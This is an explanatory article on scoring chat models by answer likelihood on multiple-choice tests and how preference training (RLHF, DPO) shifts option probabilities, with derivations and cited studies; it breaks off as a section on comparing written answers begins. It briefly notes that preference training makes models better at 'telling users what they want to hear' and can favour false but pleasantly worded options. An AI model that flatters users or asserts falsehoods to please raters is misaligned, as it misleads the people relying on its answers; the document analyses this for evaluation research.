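# Scoring chat models by answer likelihood on factual multiple-choice tests, and how trained preferences distort the result

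## How a multiple-choice test is scored by likelihood

Many tests of what a language model knows are multiple-choice, with one correct option per question. Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so an evaluator can score the test without having the model write an answer. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Many people who use this method follow the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain lm-eval, a widely used library for running such tests.

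The method assumes that the option with the highest probability is the one the model holds true. This is far from obvious for a chat model, which has been further trained to answer as an assistant. That training rewards some replies and discourages others, so an option may have a low probability because training discouraged it rather than because the model holds it false.

### From token probabilities to a score

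Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model yields a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of an option $a$ with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and the earlier tokens already in place. Such products get very small, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

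$$\log P(a\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(a_j\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

The log-likelihood of an option is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt. To compute it, lm-eval appends the option to the prompt and reads off each token's log-probability, which takes at most one run of the model per option. The option with the largest sum counts as the model's answer.

Evaluators differ over which string to score and what to do with the sum. In letter scoring the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and only the probabilities of those letters count. In sentence scoring the evaluator compares the full text of each option, usually after a prompt that contains nothing but the question. (A hybrid lists the options in the prompt and still scores their text.) Every extra token lowers the sum, so plain sentence scoring favours short options, and a common correction divides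 by length, in tokens or in characters:

$$s_{\text{token}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{m},\qquad s_{\text{char}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{\text{number of characters in }a}$$

In written-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and a program or person grades the option or fact that the reply states. This method does not use the quantities above.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. The question is what happens to the volume of water when it freezes (it grows by about nine per cent). Each word counts as one token. The last column comes from a second prompt, which lists the three options with their letters.

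| Option | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per character | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It shrinks | 0.5, 0.08 | 0.04 | −3.22 | −1.61 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| B. It expands by about nine per cent | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.0054 | −5.22 | −0.75 | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| C. It keeps the same volume | 0.5, 0.02, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.0015 | −6.50 | −1.30 | −0.27 | 0.10 |

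The options first differ at the second word, where the model gives "expands" five times the probability of "shrinks". Plain sentence scoring still picks "It shrinks", because the right option has five more words, including an exact figure, and each extra word lowers its score. Dividing by length gives the right answer, and so does letter scoring. But dividing by length also ranks option C above option A, even though the model gives "keeps" a quarter of the probability of "shrinks", because the words after "keeps" are easy to predict and raise the average.

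Researchers choose which tests to correct for length mostly by convention. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) scores 15 benchmarks by likelihood and divides by the number of characters on four of them, where the options are full texts of very uneven length. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, though not everywhere. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using candidate answers with the same number of tokens.

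### Why evaluators adopted it

Having the model write its answer is closer to how people use chat models, as Biderman and colleagues grant. But a base model, which is trained only to predict text, may not answer the question and may write a second question instead. Likelihood scoring still gives a usable measurement of such a model, and *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that this is also true of the partly trained checkpoints that developers save during training.

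Likelihood scoring also removes the need for answer extraction. A written reply may state the choice within a sentence, and a pattern-matching program that finds it in one model's replies may fail on another's because they are phrased differently. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, outsiders can't separate how well a model follows the format from how often it answers correctly. Sampling settings are another source of variation in written replies.

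The third attraction is that the model cannot reason in writing before it answers, which Borchmann counts among the method's guarantees. An evaluator testing stored facts probably wants this. But the score then reflects an answer given without written reasoning, which a chat model's ordinary reply often includes.

Likelihood scoring requires token probabilities, which many companies that sell access to a model through an interface do not release. Evaluators can get only written answers from those models.

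### Showing the options changes the test

Borchmann examines ARC, a set of school science questions split into an Easy and a Challenge part. Some of these questions make little sense when each option is considered alone. For example, one cannot judge whether "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" without knowing whether the alternatives are lizards or elephants. Using GPT-4o to classify the questions, he estimated that 21% of ARC Easy and 31% of ARC Challenge are of this kind. When he switched from scoring each option separately to listing all options in the prompt, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test.

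In that comparison, the model now sees the alternatives, and the evaluator also scores letters instead of sentences. Biderman and colleagues come closer to isolating the second change. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, they listed the options in both conditions and scored either the letters or the full texts. Mistral-7B got 58.6% by letters and 48.3% by texts. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did better by texts, with 27.6% against 24.5% by letters, where chance is 25%.

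On ARC Easy, the same GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% when the evaluators compared answer texts after the bare question and 26.5% when they compared letters. They concluded from its completions that the model was failing to follow the lettered format. So a base model with no preference training can score at chance on a letter test even when it ranks the answer texts quite well. Conversely, *Punching Above Their Weight* reports that fine-tuning a small model to produce the right label did not reliably improve its ranking of the full answers.

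Such choices can reverse a comparison between models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian base models under two plausible set-ups that differed in option format, length correction and several other respects. The two rankings were largely opposite (a rank correlation of −0.6).

Borchmann mentions that listing the options has drawbacks, since their order may influence the model's answer and the model may exploit patterns among them. He still thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks for nearly all question-answering tests.

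### Competition between wordings

Unlike a person taking a multiple-choice test, who picks from the list, a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so the listed options share it with other ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model that has understood the question will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not on the list, and "Puddle" may then score higher than "Whirlpool bath". In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" first when the right option is written as "U.S. of A."

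Their remedy asks how much the question raises the probability of an option over what it would have been anyway. The evaluator subtracts the option's log-likelihood after a neutral stub $x_0$, such as "the answer is:":

$$s_{\text{PMI}}(a)=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid x_0)$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The score adjusts for how likely each answer phrase is to begin with, so a rare phrase is not penalized for being rare. With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, the same model scored 53.5% with the correction, 57.6% with the plain sum and 77.2% with the average per token. No scoring rule was best on every test.

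The gains are better supported than the claim that competition explains them. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items of COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that each option became the prompt and the evaluator scored the same sentence after each one. With no rival wordings, plain scoring should improve, but for the largest GPT-3 it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. This may be because the reversed sentences read less naturally, but the result does not isolate competition as the cause.

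*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to bound this effect. Let $M$ be the total probability on the listed options. Rival wordings can hold at most $1-M$, so they cannot have changed the answer if $1-M$ is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the freezing-water example, the letters' probabilities add up to 0.95 and the gap is 0.25, so rival wordings cannot have changed the answer. The three sentences' probabilities add up to less than 0.05, so the bound cannot rule out a change.

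Across six models, listing the options with letters and giving one solved example brought $M$ close to 1, but accuracy did not always improve. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best when the prompt hid the options, while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had been trained to follow instructions, needed them shown. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend hiding the options and correcting the probabilities for base models, and using lettered options without correction for instruction-tuned ones. They had no strictly comparable pair of models from before and after instruction tuning, so their results do not measure the effect of that training. Still, if letter scores are misleading for a chat model, rival wordings are unlikely to be the main reason.

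### From base model to chat model

Developers pre-train a base model on passages of text, adjusting its parameters at each point to raise the probability of the token that came next. The resulting probabilities are estimates of what people are likely to write. A good base model should therefore give a high probability to a misconception that is common in print, at least in contexts like those where people repeat it.

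To turn a pretrained language model into a chat model, developers usually train it first to predict the assistant's side of example dialogues, then apply preference training. In the reward-based version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Usually a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict these ratings and then supplies most of the ratings used in training. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write that such methods make models more conversational and better at "telling users what they want to hear".

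Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but does not use a separate reward model. Developers take pairs of replies to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. They measure this change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. RLHF commonly uses a reference model too, with a penalty for diverging from it.

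These later stages can change the probability of a factual option for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as tone, length, caution, or the way an assistant phrases things.

### Calibration

An evaluator may care about the size of the probabilities as well as their order. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group $b$ by its size $n_b$:

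$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Further training can make a model less calibrated without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its mean confidence is 0.90 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its mean confidence is 0.55 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If further training raises the confidence in every answer to 0.99 but keeps the options in the same order, accuracy stays at 0.69 and the ECE rises to 0.30.

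The confidence term in this formula also depends on the scoring rule. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for instance, calculates it from length-corrected likelihoods and sorts answers into 15 groups. Rescaling the freezing-water scores to sum to 1 across the three options gives 85% confidence in the wrong answer with the plain sum and 50% confidence in the right answer with the per-token average.

### What the top-ranked option is supposed to show

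"Belief" here means an estimate of what is true that the model would use across different tasks, such as answering an exam question, correcting an essay or giving advice. It does not imply consciousness. This definition follows Herrmann and Levinstein, who say a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. A model can meet these conditions to varying degrees. They would look for such a representation in the model's internal activations, because they consider behaviour a poor guide. Likelihood scoring instead uses the model's output, and treats the option ranked first as the one the model believes.

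Evaluators still score chat models this way. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. They used lm-eval to score five open chat models ("Instruct" versions) by average log-likelihood per token. They couldn't obtain token probabilities for three closed models, so they asked those for a bare label and marked replies in any other format wrong. In the table that combines both sets of results, the best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, has 89.4% and the best closed one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has 90.9%. The 1.5-point gap may reflect the different scoring rules as well as the different models. Raimondi and colleagues defend likelihood ranking by saying that it needs no parsing, gives the same result on every run and reduces the influence of the options' order and phrasing. These advantages don't establish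 that the option an Instruct model ranks first is the one it would give if asked.

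## What preference training does to option probabilities in theory

Preference training aims to produce a model that earns high reward while staying close to the reference model. The ideal result has an exact formula, which shows how far a reward unrelated to truth can shift the probabilities of two options. Real training falls short of this ideal, sometimes badly, but the formula still helps separate effects that look alike in a test score.

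### The ideal result

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete reply. The other symbols are:

- $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model in training gives to the reply;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that the reference model gives to it;
- $r(x,y)$, the reward for the reply;
- $\beta$, a positive number that sets how heavily the developer penalises departures from the reference model.

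For each prompt, reward-based training tries to find the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

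To solve this, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

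$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), credit the result to earlier work, and build DPO on it.

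*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. This evidence is about which replies earn reward, which may have little to do with which replies are true. The paper also shows that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

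For two options $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The last term is the reward tilt. A reward gap equal to $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e$ (about 2.7). Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

A reward gap of 0.1 may sound negligible or large depending on the scale, so it helps to convert it into ratings. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ at $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. A gap of 0.1 then means that raters prefer $a$ 52.5% of the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the tilt directly in these terms. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $a$, ideal training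 multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a 60:40 preference multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, which is about 58. Small majorities among raters can therefore produce large changes in probability.

### A style reward can reverse the ranking

Suppose the reference model gives 0.6 to the true option and 0.3 to a false one, and the false option is phrased in slightly warmer words that raters like. If $\beta=0.1$ and the false option's reward is 0.1 higher, the odds of the true option over the false one fall from 2 to $2/e\approx0.74$. The true option's share of their combined probability drops from 67% to 42%, so the model gets the question wrong under likelihood scoring.

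The false option overtakes the true one once the gap exceeds $\beta\log 2\approx0.07$, which corresponds to 51.7% of raters preferring the false option. With a heavier penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the same gap of 0.1 leaves the true option with 62%, and about 59% of raters would have to prefer the false option for the order to flip. A more confident reference model also helps, but even if it favours the true option 99 to 1, a 61% preference for the false option is enough to reverse the order at $\beta=0.1$.

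This calculation does not involve any change in what the model represents as true. The same arithmetic applies if raters dislike the true option for being blunt, too technical or unwelcome.

### A reward for correctness sharpens the probabilities

Suppose raters reward only correct answers, and the model's beliefs in three options are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the reference probabilities. Let the expected reward for each option be $c$ times the belief in it, with $c/\beta=5$. The tilt multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{3}$, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^{0.5}$, and after rescaling they become about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

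The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but calibration gets worse. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the first option is right 60% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 0.89, which is 29 points too high.

A correctness reward preserves the order of the options only when the reference model already ranks them as the beliefs do. It may not, because a popular misconception can be highly probable as text. Rafailov and colleagues make the related point that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people share, but not to assert it in half of its answers. If the reference model gives 0.3 to the true option and 0.6 to the misconception, while the beliefs give 0.6 and 0.3, then with the same $c/\beta=5$ the true option ends up with 69% of the probability the two options share. Here preference training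 reverses the ranking and makes the likelihood score a better guide to belief, so a changed ranking does not prove distortion.

### One temperature can undo some changes

A special case arises when the reward is proportional to the reference model's own log-probability, $r(x,y)=k\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This could happen roughly if raters like whatever the reference model already finds likely. Substituting into the formula gives

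$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

This is the same as lowering the temperature, a setting that divides all log-probabilities by a constant before rescaling. With $k/\beta=1.5$ the exponent is 2.5, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. Dividing the new log-probabilities by 2.5 brings back the original numbers exactly. (Researchers who fitted a temperature to one chat model arrived at 2.5, in work covered in the section on calibration.)

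The correctness reward produced similar numbers, but no single temperature fully reverses them. A temperature that restores the two-to-one odds between the first and second options gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, which are close to the original beliefs. A temperature correction can therefore work quite well even when its assumption is false. It cannot restore the original order in the style example, because dividing every log-probability by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

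### Refusals take probability from every option

Chat models also learn to decline some questions. Suppose the options start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after training a refusal such as "I can't help with that" takes 90% of the probability. If every option shrinks in the same proportion, they fall to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and dividing by their total restores the original values. A likelihood score that uses the plain sum of log-probabilities doesn't need this step, because it only compares the options with each other. If the same model were scored on its written answers, it would refuse nine times out of ten.

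This requires only a modest reward gap. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.68 in favour of refusing is enough, which means about two thirds of raters prefer the refusal.

Rescaling fails when training also penalises the content of one option. If the true option receives an additional penalty of 0.1 and the model still refuses 90% of the time, the options have probabilities of about 0.036, 0.048 and 0.016. Rescaling gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, which ranks the false option first. The refusal rate is the same with or without the additional penalty, so an evaluator cannot use it to tell which case applies.

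Refusals can also change the ranking of options when scores are corrected for length, even if they reduce every option's probability by the same proportion. Consider a two-token option with log-likelihood −1.0 and a six-token option with −3.6. Per token they score −0.50 and −0.60, so the short option ranks higher. If refusals take up 90% of the probability, both log-likelihoods fall by 2.3. The scores per token become −1.65 and −0.98, and the long option ranks higher because its loss is divided over more tokens. An evaluator who corrects for length would first have to estimate the loss and add it back.

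### Sentence scoring and letter scoring

The formula describes complete replies. In sentence scoring, an evaluator usually measures the probability that a reply *begins* with the text of an option, whatever follows. Adding up all such replies gives

$$\pi^*(\text{begins with }a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{begins with }a)}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\;y\text{ begins with }a\right]$$

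where the expectation runs over the ways in which the reference model would continue. The option's text is part of every reply in this average. Its tone, length and wording therefore affect the reward directly, as does any reluctance to assert its content.

Letter scoring moves the option text into the prompt, where it is the same for every reply. The replies are now "A" or "B", and neither letter is more polite than the other, so a reward for style should have little effect on the comparison. It can still have an effect if the model usually writes out the option's text after the letter, because the average over continuations then includes the reward for that text. Raters may also object to a letter because of the claim it stands for. Since the same parameters produce all replies, training on ordinary sentences may also change the letter probabilities in ways that the reward does not specify.

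If style rewards are the main source of distortion, preference training should disturb rankings more on tests that score full answer sentences than on tests that score only answer letters. Rewarding correctness gives no reason to expect this difference, because a model earns the same reward for choosing the right letter as for stating the right sentence.

### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

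The sharpening example raises the question of whether a chat model's probabilities should match its beliefs at all. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that they should not. The paper distinguishes distribution estimation, in which a model learns how often each output occurs in the process that generated its data, from response prediction, in which the goal is to return a single output that scores as well as possible. Pre-training is distribution estimation, while much of the later training pushes a model towards response prediction.

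They illustrate this with a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. If a model completes a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how people write about coins, including any habit of mentioning heads more often. But if a user asks the model to predict an unseen toss, the model is most accurate if it always answers "heads". It is then right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it answers "heads" at random in 60% of cases. So the ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 1, even though the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. To learn the coin's bias, the user should ask the model to state it.

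Wagner and Abend apply this to the common finding that chat models are overconfident, meaning that the probability of an answer exceeds the rate at which it is right. They call the usual interpretation of this finding a category error because the two distributions "were never supposed to coincide". They argue that a good predictor should concentrate probability on its best guess, and they recommend that models report probabilities explicitly in their replies. In the abstract on the conference's website, under the title *Position*, they call this the only theoretically sound method, but in the full text they also allow for training a separate probability estimator.

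The paper argues against treating token probabilities as reliable estimates of how likely events in the world are. One version of that approach relies on the probabilities of ordinary text, perhaps after a simple transformation. The paper's objection is reporting bias. Writers seldom mention that a yellow banana is yellow, so language models lean towards describing bananas as green. The other version accepts the probabilities even when the prompt asks the model for an answer, and the paper uses the coin example against it.

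Their argument explains overconfidence well, but it is weaker against likelihood scoring than it may appear. They write that a prediction model's probabilities are guaranteed only to identify the highest-ranking answer, which is all an accuracy score uses. In the sharpening example, a model with 0.89 confidence and 60% accuracy is badly calibrated, but its first-ranked option is still its best guess every time, and the order of the other options is also preserved. Poor calibration alone therefore does not show that the ranking has stopped tracking belief.

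"Category error" also seems too strong for a model trained with a KL penalty. Such a model is not a pure predictor, since the penalty keeps some probability on the other options. When the reward acts like a lower temperature, the original probabilities are fully recoverable, so we can reasonably call the result a distorted measurement of them.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares ways of training the small chat model Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. So putting a question to a model does not by itself break the link between probability and correctness. When the training examples contain true answers and the objective is to predict them, the best probabilities are the rates at which each answer is right. This is consistent with Wagner and Abend, who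 allow that text probabilities match events when the data report those events faithfully. But knowing which kind of probability a model gives requires looking at the training objective as well as the form of the prompt.

The formula also explains the DPO result. In those runs, the preferred reply on classification questions was the correct label, the rejected reply was a random wrong label, and $\beta$ was 0.05. If the model's information supports one label over another by only 60:40, ideal training multiplies the odds by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, which makes the model extremely confident in an uncertain answer.

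The guarantee about the top answer holds only if training scores responses on correctness. Wagner and Abend describe the quality of a response in terms of truthfulness and avoiding harm. A model that predicts the best-scoring response under such a mixture may rank a false or evasive option first even when it represents another as true. Their distinction therefore explains why option probabilities sharpen, but it does not rule out a reversal in the ranking.

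### Training often stops far from the optimum

Korbak and colleagues say preference training can go wrong because the developer defines the wrong target or because training fails to reach it. The worked examples so far all concern the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. The size of the tilt then depends on when the developer stops training, as well as on $\beta$.

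The best evidence about missed targets comes from DPO. Its loss for a prompt with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one, which they called ranking accuracy. It was below 60% on most common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO reached 54% with length correction and 42% without, while ideal training would have given 98% and 99% respectively (medians over a range of values for $\beta$). Llama 2 7B Chat, trained with RLHF, reached 53% and 40%. The figures without length correction are lower partly because raters often prefer the longer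 reply.

They then trained three models with DPO and tracked individual preference pairs. At the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the gap in pairs already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues' theorem suggests that preference training can reorder short answer options more easily than long replies. If the reference model favours the rejected reply by a log-ratio of $c$, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Training starts from a loss of 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.007 for two long replies that differ by $c=50$, but only to 0.659 for two short options with odds of two to one ($c=0.69$). Chen and colleagues did observe that the pairs that were hard to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. Their finding that training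 hardly changes rankings is based on whole conversational replies from one dataset, so it should not be taken to show that the order of short factual options is stable when training rewards style.

They also found that ranking given strings more accurately does not ensure that a model writes better answers. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which a judge model preferred the trained model's own replies. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the quality of the replies fell.

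Later papers qualify the general conclusion but do not overturn it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) still lists difficulty in correcting wrong rankings as a known limit of DPO. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested methods that train on ranked lists of replies, and all of them brought the models' rankings closer to the target ranking. The failure that Chen and colleagues documented therefore does not occur with every kind of preference training.

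Training can even reverse an order that the raters' preferences support. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a minimal example with three replies, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with only one adjustable parameter. After DPO on ten comparisons of each pair, the model gave the replies probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, so the best reply came first. With the same rewards, but 50 comparisons between the first and third replies and five for each of the other pairs, the probabilities were 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the best reply came last. The final order can therefore depend on which pairs the developer compared most often. A large language model has vastly more parameters, so the example proves only that such a reversal is possible.

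### Training barely constrains replies that it never sees

The formula assigns a probability to every possible string, but reinforcement learning applies the reward only to replies the model produces during training. A string with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up, so its reward rarely has any direct influence. Its probability still changes, because all probabilities must add up to 1 and because learning from other replies carries over to it.

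A chat model asked about freezing water will probably write a full explanation, so a bare "It keeps the same volume" may never occur among its training samples. Sentence scoring then compares options for which the reward tilt is least likely to hold. A single letter is a more natural reply to a lettered question, but only if the training included such questions.

DPO's loss constrains the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies but not their absolute values, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement" and examined where the lost probability goes.

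The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one preferred and one rejected token. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to variants such as lower-case "yes". The second outcome is harmless to a user, but a scorer that looks only for the capitalised token would record a large drop in the probability of "Yes".

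One explanation for why DPO can lower the probability of the preferred reply starts with how a model computes token probabilities. The model represents the prompt as a vector, and each token has its own vector. The better the two match, the more probable the token. A DPO update moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and what remains may point towards "Yes". The effect is stronger when the model represents the two replies more similarly.

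The effect also appeared in realistic training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar replies prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies towards zero, and looks for objectives that avoid it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this displacement to earlier reports that DPO harms performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few replies are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows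 both replies losing probability in a small model, while outputs the model was already confident in become more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises this "squeezing effect" as taking probability from every reply except the most confident one.

Squeezing would look much like sharpening from a correctness reward in a test score, because both raise the leading option's probability. But squeezing needs no reward for correctness, so it would strengthen a wrong leading answer as readily as a right one. Displacement of the "Yes" kind is worse for a ranking because it can raise the probability of an option that no rater compared with the others.

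### What one chat-model score cannot reveal

Suppose that an evaluator measures a chat model on a question with two options and finds 42% of the shared probability on the true one. Even if training had reached its optimum, with $\beta=0.1$, each row of this table would produce that number:

| Reference model's share on the true option | Reward for the true option minus reward for the false one |
|---|---|
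| 90% | −0.25 |
| 67% | −0.10 |
| 42% | 0 |
| 20% | +0.11 |

The chat model's probabilities are the same in both rows. In the top row, training sharply lowered the probability of an answer that the reference model rated as very likely. In the bottom row, training rewarded the true option and roughly doubled its share, though the false option is still more probable.

A chat model's probabilities alone cannot rule out any reference model that gives every reply a positive probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any such reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, every reward $r$ corresponds to some trained model $\pi$ through $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. The same equation also gives a reward that would turn any such reference model into the observed chat model.

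With access to the reference model, we could measure how much preference training shifted each option's probability, but we would still be uncertain which option the model believes. The reference model's probabilities also reflect how people wrote the example dialogues and the pre-training text. A false option may get the highest probability because the model believes it, because the misconception is common in print, or because raters disliked how the true option sounded.

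## Experiments that score one chat model by option probability and by its written answer

To compare a chat model's option probabilities with its written answers, an evaluator records the most probable option for each question, has the model write a reply to the same question, and counts how often the two answers differ. If they differ often, the likelihood score does not predict what a user would read. The differences do not show which answer the model believes, because preference training shaped both the probabilities and the written replies.

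### Letters and replies in six chat models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, made this comparison for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and three chat models from Mistral. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. The survey questions have no right answers, but many touch on subjects that developers train chat models to avoid. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

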